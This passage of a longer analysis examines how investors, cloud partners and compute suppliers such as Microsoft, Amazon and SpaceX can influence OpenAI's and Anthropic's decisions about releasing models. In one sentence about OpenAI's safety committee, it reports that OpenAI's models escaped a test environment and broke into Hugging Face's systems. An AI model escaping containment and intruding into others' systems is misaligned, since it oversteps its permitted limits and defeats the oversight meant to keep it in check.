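Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance investors' interests with the public's. They must own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade publicly, a smaller stake worth at least $2 million. Amazon and Google each own far more than 2% of Anthropic. But courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, so a suit over delaying a release for safety reasons would probably fail.

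### Who controls OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that sells ChatGPT. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This power comes from special rights, so the Foundation doesn't need a majority of the shares. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. Microsoft's stake had fallen to 25% by June 2026 and 24% by September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft didn't explain the fall, though issuing shares to new investors normally reduces existing shareholders' percentages.

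OpenAI's rules also protect release decisions specifically. Under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, attached to the reorganisation, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not investors' profits, on safety and security matters. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand changes to a model or halt its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused others by asking for more data, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

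This is some of the best evidence that a developer with large outside investors can still delay a model. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI said which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether Microsoft or anyone else stood to lose by it, because a short delay with little effect on anyone's interests would be a poor test of that ability.

In practice, the committee can use its power to stop a release only if someone tells it about the danger. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign couldn't establish whether the committee had known about earlier escapes.

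Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards in 2025 as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman. The conditions required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

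The Foundation's shares and rights to further shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That money could pay for a great deal of charity. But the Foundation is meant to put the mission ahead of investors' profits, and it gains from the same rise in OpenAI's value as they do. If OpenAI goes public, its founding documents will have to preserve the Foundation's powers, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that they will.

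In both companies, a cloud provider can't outvote the people who decide on releases. Anthropic relies mainly on its founders to resist investors, which works only while the founders want to. OpenAI relies on a separate body with written power to stop a model's release, but its members must be well informed and willing to use that power.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had already tried to use strong formal powers against the wishes of its investors and staff. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and Microsoft had no seat on it despite having promised OpenAI about $13 billion. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes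 before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

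Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft received its observer seat soon afterwards.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman throughout. It gave way because staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the board would soon have had no company to run. Microsoft could offer them jobs at little risk because it already had a licence to OpenAI's models. Nadella told an interviewer at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", a remark FTC staff later quoted. The staff's threat was much easier to carry out because a single employer had the chips, the money and the rights to continue the work.

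Microsoft may still not have decided the outcome. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors lost support because they barely explained their decision. Nadella also said publicly that Microsoft could work with Altman at either company. It is hard to know whether 700 people would have threatened to leave without Microsoft's offer. The suggestion that Microsoft had helped bring Altman back was part of the background to the CMA's inquiry, according to Macfarlanes.

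The dispute was also about Altman himself rather than a model. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in him and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors may lose trust in someone who misinforms them about safety even if no particular product worries them.

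A board that blocked a launch could face the same threat of a mass departure, but a similar revolt seems less likely because few launches would matter to employees as much as Altman's dismissal did. A more realistic danger is that directors who remember 2023 will avoid a fight with the chief executive.

### Funding that depended on corporate change

Investors had learned from the crisis that a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking them. They also disliked OpenAI's limit on their returns. Under the old structure, any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer explains. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years.

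In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead OpenAI's next funding round, of up to $40 billion, which had a closer deadline. OpenAI was to receive $10 billion first and the rest later in the year, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company hadn't reorganised by the end of December.

OpenAI did reorganise, but it dropped its first plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Former employees and charities had objected to that plan, and the two attorneys general were already examining it. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the reorganisation in October, removing the limit on returns, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money by the end of the year. Investors got the financial terms they had wanted, while regulators preserved most of the nonprofit's formal control, which investors might have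 preferred to end. The funding deadline put strong pressure on OpenAI, even if its management wanted much the same change for its own reasons.

Microsoft also got something in return for its agreement. OpenAI announced Microsoft's support for the reorganisation as part of a new contract between them. According to Infobae, the contract loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Neither company has said how much of that commitment was in exchange for Microsoft's consent. But a partner that can block a reorganisation on which other investors' money depends is well placed to make demands, including ones unrelated to the reorganisation.

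Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, also in parts. It would pay $15 billion at the start and $35 billion more once OpenAI had met certain conditions, which the companies didn't name in their announcement. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the conditions could include a stock market listing or the achievement of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. The $35 billion is slightly more than OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

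Both reported conditions could affect the launch of a model, though neither mentions one. A company preparing to list its shares wants to show investors growing sales and new products, which makes a long safety delay more awkward. A payment for reaching general intelligence would reward OpenAI for making a strong claim about its own system, and the easiest way to support that claim is to let people use the system. These are inferences from the reported terms, and the full contract may contain protections that change them.

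Anthropic has accepted conditional money too. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to it, some of which depends on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by Augment, a firm that trades private companies' shares. Amazon has called these milestones commercial. If they are sales targets, delaying a model could cost Anthropic some of Amazon's money as well as sales. But Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it could do without a payment from Amazon much more easily than a developer that needed the money for immediate expenses.

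## Partners' rights to use and sell a developer's models

A partner that holds a copy of a model and a licence to use it can launch the model itself, whereas a shareholder who wants an early launch has to persuade the company's directors. Microsoft has been such a partner to OpenAI for years, and has put OpenAI's models into its search engine, office software and coding tools.

A partner's ability to keep using a model depends as much on having a copy as on having a licence. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on suitable machines, but a customer that only sends requests to the developer's servers can lose access quickly. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding-assistant start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice. If Windsurf had held Claude's weights and a long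 licence, Anthropic would probably have had to go to court to stop it using the model.

A licensed partner also has less need for threats. In the test described earlier, the partner gets its early launch only if the developer gives in, but a licensed partner can launch while the developer is still testing. This makes the developer's caution less valuable. Suppose the developer in the invented example would give up $700 million for three more months of tests. If a licensed partner serves half the market and launches at once, the tests protect only the other half. The developer might then give up only $350 million for them, so a much weaker threat would change its mind.

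### What a licence can include

Companies usually describe these licences as covering "IP", or intellectual property, a term that can include very different rights. A use right lets the partner build the model into its own products, so the partner decides when the product launches, who gets it and which filters it has. A resale right lets the partner sell access to other businesses, which then build their own products.

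While an exclusivity term lasts, the developer can't grant the same right to anyone else, or can't sell through other clouds. A first-launch right is milder and sets only where a product appears first. A right to research methods covers the know-how behind the model, which a partner could use to train a similar model of its own. The developer might have no say over that model's release.

Use rights are the biggest problem for a developer that wants to hold back a dangerous model. Much depends on when the licence starts to cover a model. If coverage starts at release, the developer still controls the first launch, but if it starts when training ends, the partner may be able to launch a model that the developer has decided to hold back.

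### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing power but feared that building a product would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI" (pre-artificial general intelligence) technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, said that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission (Kahn, 2019).

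Microsoft gained broader rights in 2020, when it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella warned colleagues by email that OpenAI could overtake Microsoft as Microsoft had overtaken IBM. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

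Nadella explained the email in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted access to the technology in return. The licence protected Microsoft against that dependence and gave it a way to act without OpenAI's agreement.

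Microsoft's January 2023 agreement with OpenAI made Azure the only cloud for all of OpenAI's work, including its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. Microsoft would use the models across its consumer and business products, and each company could "independently commercialize" the resulting technology (Microsoft, 2023). OpenAI (2023) put more emphasis on its independent research and nonprofit governance. Both sources are promotional announcements rather than contracts, but "independently" suggests that neither company needed the other's permission to launch a product.

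Nadella said in court that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026). He had sounded more confident during the crisis of November 2023, when he said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them". He said he was trying to reassure customers that Microsoft's products would keep working, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

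Messages from the same days show that Nadella also had some influence on the choice of OpenAI's directors. He objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. One candidate he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. Microsoft had no formal control over the choice, but OpenAI had good reason to listen to a company that could carry on with its technology if OpenAI collapsed.

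### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed launches jointly through a Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures they set up in 2021, according to a paper Microsoft wrote for the UK government's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023). They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Staff then wrote up the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. After the joint review, Microsoft reviewed each product itself. GPT-4 was among the models that went through the process.

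The review board could have given OpenAI and Microsoft a say over each other's launches. But Microsoft described no penalty for skipping a review, and in 2022 it apparently skipped one. It tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India without the review board's approval, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a meeting of OpenAI's board at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

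Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In February 2023, it had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020, but it did not mention the more recent test.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. If OpenAI staff advised Microsoft against it, some of them knew, yet Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership didn't hear of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, in which case Altman's silence at the board meeting would prove little.

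McCauley also testified in the 2026 trial. According to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'*, she said Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had cleared the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India without a safety board review. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after the Bing test, so the article may have merged two incidents. If Altman did try to avoid a review, Microsoft's rights explain only part of the board's weakness.

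The India test is perhaps the clearest known case of a partner deploying a developer's model against the developer's advice. OpenAI doesn't appear to have punished Microsoft for it. Negotiations over Microsoft's next $10 billion investment gave OpenAI a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, although no public evidence shows this is why it kept quiet.

### Bing's launch in February 2023

A few months later, on 7 February 2023, Microsoft used its rights to launch a new version of Bing that could hold a conversation. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the chatbot ran partly on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name five weeks after the Bing launch, on 14 March, so the public first used OpenAI's most capable model in another company's product.

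Before Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, OpenAI reportedly urged it to slow down and warned of inaccurate and unpredictable answers (Warren, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Within days of the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney, and the unsettling conversation made the newspaper's front page. Users in India had seen similar behaviour months earlier (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*), so Microsoft could also have learned of the problem from its own tests.

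Microsoft's paper for the UK summit describes a more careful process. Its testers worked with OpenAI on the model and then on Bing itself, which Microsoft opened to a limited group before a wider release. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in each conversation because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. This testing doesn't rule out a rushed release, since a company can test carefully in whatever time its schedule allows.

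The people who told the Wall Street Journal about OpenAI's warning may have wanted Microsoft to take the blame for Sydney, its Bing chatbot. A warning to go slowly is also weaker than an objection, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only ten weeks earlier. But even on the account most favorable to Microsoft, OpenAI could only advise on a launch date that Microsoft controlled. A launch that a developer doesn't control can also harm the developer, since people who read about Sydney learned that it used OpenAI's technology.

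### The clause on general intelligence

OpenAI had kept one way to withhold a model from Microsoft. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms excluded AGI, as VentureBeat reported. Shortly before the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI said that the six directors of its nonprofit would decide when it had "attained AGI", which it defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In principle, the board could therefore withhold a system it thought too powerful to sell by declaring it AGI.

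In December 2024 The Information reported that the 2023 contract treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, a detail missing from OpenAI's public description (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. On this definition, Microsoft would lose access only when it was likely to receive its return. Later press reports described two tests in the contract, one based on the judgement of OpenAI's board and one on profits, which may be why the accounts differ.

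Three other problems would have made the clause hard to use for safety:

- It applied only to AGI. A model could be very good at breaking into computer systems and still be far from doing most people's jobs, in which case Microsoft's licence would cover it.
- It offered no temporary delay. The board couldn't use the clause to ask Microsoft to wait three months.
- In 2023 OpenAI trained and ran everything on Azure. It would have been cutting Microsoft off from a system that needed Microsoft's machines.

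OpenAI's board couldn't keep Altman out for a week, so it would also have struggled to take on Microsoft. The AGI clause was probably more useful in negotiations than for stopping a launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI early, and OpenAI could benefit from that worry without declaring anything.

The clause also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had discussed removing the clause because it could put off Microsoft and other large investors. An investor has less reason to pay for ever more powerful models if it might lose access to the most powerful one. OpenAI's need for money therefore gave it a reason to give up the one contractual power it had to withhold a model.

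### Windsurf and the revisions of 2025

In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's only cloud provider in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new orders for computing capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) said that its rights to use OpenAI's technology in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, would continue through 2030, and that OpenAI's API would stay exclusive to Azure. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to build extra capacity for its own use, mainly for research and training, and Microsoft said it had given that approval.

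The licence also complicated OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf, a deal agreed in May 2025 for about $3 billion, according to press reports. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have extended to Windsurf's, and Microsoft sells a competing coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. OpenAI reportedly wanted an exemption, but the two companies couldn't agree on one. The deal collapsed in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its staff, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

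These reports relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft's rights may not have been the only difficulty. But the case shows how a broad licence can affect a developer's plans for technology it doesn't yet own. Buying Windsurf would have given OpenAI another product for offering its models to programmers. Microsoft's rights could make Windsurf less valuable to OpenAI even if Microsoft didn't block the purchase.

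The contract of October 2025, which came with OpenAI's reorganisation, did include an exemption for OpenAI's consumer devices. It also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies, and ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on computing capacity. Two other changes concerned deployment directly:

- OpenAI could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.
- OpenAI could now sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud.

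The wording implies that Microsoft's rights had restricted both. It is unclear how strictly, because OpenAI had already released two open-weight models that August, perhaps with Microsoft's agreement. Still, the terms are unusually direct evidence that a cloud provider's contract can affect how a developer releases a model and to whom.

In the same contract, OpenAI gave up most of its power to withhold models from Microsoft. OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but Microsoft could have kept using the models. OpenAI didn't define the guardrails in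 the announcement or say who would judge whether they were appropriate, which could matter if the companies disagreed about a dangerous system.

Microsoft's rights to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defines this research to include models meant only for internal use. OpenAI may therefore be unable to withhold a model from Microsoft by keeping it internal, although it is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft could put such a model into a product. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI itself. Until AGI was declared, any models it built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology would be subject to limits on computing power, but these limits were far above what leading models used at the time.

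OpenAI had little time to hold out for better terms. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an October 2025 article in The Verge, noted that the company needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise before the year-end funding deadline.

### Amazon and the revision of April 2026

In February 2026 Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). The deal came with Amazon's investment in OpenAI. It was debatable whether Microsoft's contract with OpenAI allowed this, because OpenAI's API had to stay on Azure while its other products could run on any cloud, and a platform on which customers build agents resembles both an API and a separate product.

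Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud would breach their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. Microsoft complained but didn't sue. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves, and the companies published them on 27 April.

The table compares the four sets of terms, mostly as the companies announced them.

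| | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Covers technology short of AGI | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal | Azure is the "primary" partner |
| Sales of OpenAI's products | API on Azure only | API on Azure only | API on Azure, other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
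| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decides | OpenAI's board decides | Expert panel must verify | No longer affects the terms |

In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap that The Information reported as $38 billion. Until the payments reach that cap, Microsoft still gains when OpenAI sells more, including through Amazon.

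Microsoft and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It says only that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, The Verge and The Decoder all took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

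The removal had a limited effect on deployment because OpenAI had already lost the power in October 2025 to withhold later models from Microsoft. The April terms ended the remaining effects of an AGI declaration, which mostly concerned money and exclusivity. They also removed a commercial incentive for OpenAI to call a system AGI.

The OpenAI Foundation can still halt the release of a model, as Not For Private Gain emphasises. Whether a halt would also bind Microsoft depends on when the licence begins to cover a model and what the guardrails require, and the companies have published neither. Microsoft might well respect a halt anyway, since it has its own safety reviews and a reputation to protect. If it chose not to, OpenAI's safety committee would have lost much of its power.

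Customers soon had more places to buy OpenAI's models. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said on the day of the announcement that the company's products would be available on all clouds, according to w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*. OpenAI has since begun selling through Amazon. Azure still gets new products first, but the published terms don't specify how long its head start lasts. A lead of several months would give Microsoft real influence over how OpenAI plans a launch, but a few hours would hardly matter.

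### Anthropic's narrower deal with Amazon

Anthropic hasn't granted Amazon rights comparable to those Microsoft has over OpenAI's models, according to Mondaq's commentary on the two partnerships. Amazon resells Claude through Bedrock and supplies computing power, but it has no known general right to build whatever it likes with the model. If Anthropic wanted to hold back a new model, Amazon would have to persuade or threaten it to get access, whereas Microsoft might be able to use a new OpenAI model even if OpenAI objected.

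Mondaq's commentary relies on public information, and Anthropic's contracts with Amazon are private. Amazon hosts Claude on its own machines, so Amazon's lack of control comes from the contract rather than a technical barrier. FTC staff found that one developer effectively couldn't launch on its own service before launching on its partner's cloud, which shows that a resale agreement can limit a developer even without a broad licence.

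The difference may come from when the companies signed. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory that needed money and computing power, and Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund it. Anthropic sought large investments in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much such models could earn, and it could play Amazon and Google off against each other. Its founders had also been at OpenAI during the early Microsoft deal. A new developer with only one willing backer would probably get terms closer to OpenAI's, even if it disliked them.

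### Whether dependence fades as a developer grows

OpenAI's history suggests that a developer can outgrow some of its dependence. In 2023 it was allowed to use only one cloud, and by 2026 it could choose freely. It reached its agreement with Amazon before settling with Microsoft, which rewrote its contract with OpenAI instead of enforcing it. OpenAI had found alternatives to Microsoft, which in Emerson's terms made it less dependent. Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI and would have hurt itself by blocking a $50 billion investment.

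Most of the freedom OpenAI gained by renegotiating its deal with Microsoft was over where it could buy computing power and sell its models. Microsoft's right to use those models was extended from 2030 to 2032 and now covers systems that the original deal excluded. OpenAI therefore has fewer ways to withhold a model from Microsoft, which may matter more than its new freedom to someone worried about a dangerous model reaching the public.

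OpenAI's costs rose with its sales, and Amazon provides part of the money to cover them. Amazon now has an exclusive right over Frontier, conditions on most of its investment, and an order from OpenAI for two gigawatts of its Trainium AI chips. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did, but it isn't clear that it depends less on cloud providers overall. Having several partners does make each one easier to refuse, unless they all want the same thing.

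Microsoft has also launched three AI models of its own that compete with OpenAI's, and The Next Web argues that it gave up exclusivity because it no longer needed it. If so, the April terms partly reflect Microsoft's growing independence rather than OpenAI's strength. That could make OpenAI less secure in a later dispute, because Microsoft would lose less by carrying out a threat if it had good models of its own. Microsoft would also have less reason to insist on launching an OpenAI model that OpenAI wanted to hold back.

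## Contracts for computing power and the supplier's power to end them

A company that only rents out chips can stop renting them to a developer, and without machines the developer has nothing to sell, whatever rights it has kept. The company can't launch the developer's model itself, as Microsoft may be able to do under its licence. How serious the threat of losing the chips is depends on the contract and on how long the developer would need to move to another supplier.

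### The terms that give one side the upper hand

Contracts for compute can last ten years, but the supplier may be able to end them sooner. During the non-cancellable period, either side can normally leave only if the other seriously breaks the contract. After that, either may be able to leave by giving notice. If either side can end a three-year contract on 90 days' notice, the developer can count on the machines for only the next 90 days.

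Even short notice of termination helps a developer resist a supplier's demands. In the hypothetical example of a supplier demanding an early launch, the developer needed six months to replace the machines and stood to lose $1,200 million. With 90 days' notice, it would be without them for only about three months and lose $600 million. That is less than it was willing to give up for its safety tests, so it could refuse the demand.

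Contracts also determine who gets computing power when chips are scarce. Amazon sells spare capacity at a discount as "spot instances", which it can take back with two minutes' warning. A large developer reserves its machines in advance, but it still has to compete for anything extra, sometimes with the supplier's own products. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in January 2026 that new chips went first to the company's Copilot assistants and its research teams. She said Azure would have grown faster if its customers had received all the new chips.

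Cloud providers' standard terms usually let them suspend customers who break their acceptable-use rules, and the provider normally decides for itself whether a customer has broken them. Large developers negotiate their own contracts and may have limited this power, but Anthropic hasn't published the full text of its agreements.

The type of chip affects how easily a developer can leave its supplier. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Switching between them is slow, so a developer that loses machines may have to replace them with the same type, which fewer companies can supply.

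### Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX

SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, but by May he was renting Anthropic a data centre.

Anthropic needed machines quickly because it had a "severe compute deficit", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Amodei said revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. SpaceX was about to go public and had spare capacity because it had moved its own training out of Colossus 1, its Memphis data centre. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

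The companies then enlarged the deal several times. SpaceX first disclosed payments of $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that the total could reach at most $120.5 billion by 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's main contracts from its prospectus.

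| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to correct |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
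| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After an uncorrected serious breach, or for parts Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | After missed targets or an uncorrected serious breach |

SpaceXAI can also withdraw on 90 days' notice after the fixed periods. Infobae (2026) estimates that if SpaceXAI gave notice on the day each period ended, Anthropic would lose the machines in late April and late June 2027.

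Early accounts of the lease's fixed period differed. On 28 May Musk described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice afterwards. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) reported that SpaceX amended its prospectus a few days later to give an initial term of three months. Both may describe the same arrangement, since three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days. Investors had first read of payments running through May 2029, and Barchart (2026) complained that a supposed $45 billion contract was really a six-month rental.

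Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short lease term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but added that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The agreements also cover machines at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 when it signed them, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX could therefore take machines back for its own models even without a dispute over Claude.

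### Musk's condition about harm to humanity

Musk also wrote in a May post that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". The post doesn't define such actions. Willison, who reproduced it, assumed that Musk would decide what counted.

It is unclear whether the harm condition in Musk's post has any legal force. Fortune (2026) noted that it wasn't in the formal press release and might not be in the contract. The passage on the agreements in SpaceX's prospectus mentions 90 days' notice but no condition about harm. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX left the agreements out of its June filing and justified this by citing the 90-day exit. The agreements could therefore contain a harm clause, but Musk's post is the only known evidence for it.

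Such a clause would matter most during the fixed periods, when SpaceX otherwise has to keep supplying Anthropic. After March 2027, SpaceX could give notice for any reason. Musk's definition of harm could also be broad. In February he complained that Claude was biased against certain groups of people, which concerns what a model says rather than physical danger. If Anthropic thought the condition was real, it might avoid launches or answers that Musk was likely to object to, even if he never mentioned the condition again.

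Musk has also given some reassurance. He said he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed by their work to make Claude safe, and he compared renting out compute to SpaceX launching competitors' satellites on fair terms. SpaceX also has a commercial reason not to cut Anthropic off over a vague complaint, because it wants other AI companies as customers and they would notice.

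### How much SpaceX needs Anthropic

SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". IBTimes UK reported that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, had identified the customer as Anthropic. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out AI computing power, including to Google, and Musk has sidelined some of his own projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

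SpaceX would lose a third of its revenue by ending the deal, which gives Anthropic some protection, but only until SpaceX found new customers, and that might not take long. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, and, according to Musk, wants more capacity. SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new machines were paying for themselves in less than a year, and a supplier that can charge such high prices can replace a customer fairly easily.

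Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX is also growing quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its compute, or about $1.9 billion a month. It will soon owe SpaceX alone $3.1 billion a month.

Both companies have the same right to leave, so which of them can use it as a threat will probably depend on the chip market. If chips are scarce in spring 2027, SpaceX can easily rent the machines to someone else and Anthropic will struggle to replace them. If there is a surplus, Anthropic could use the threat to seek a lower price. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X in November, the deal wouldn't last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company is known to have given notice.

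### Contracts that Anthropic can't easily leave

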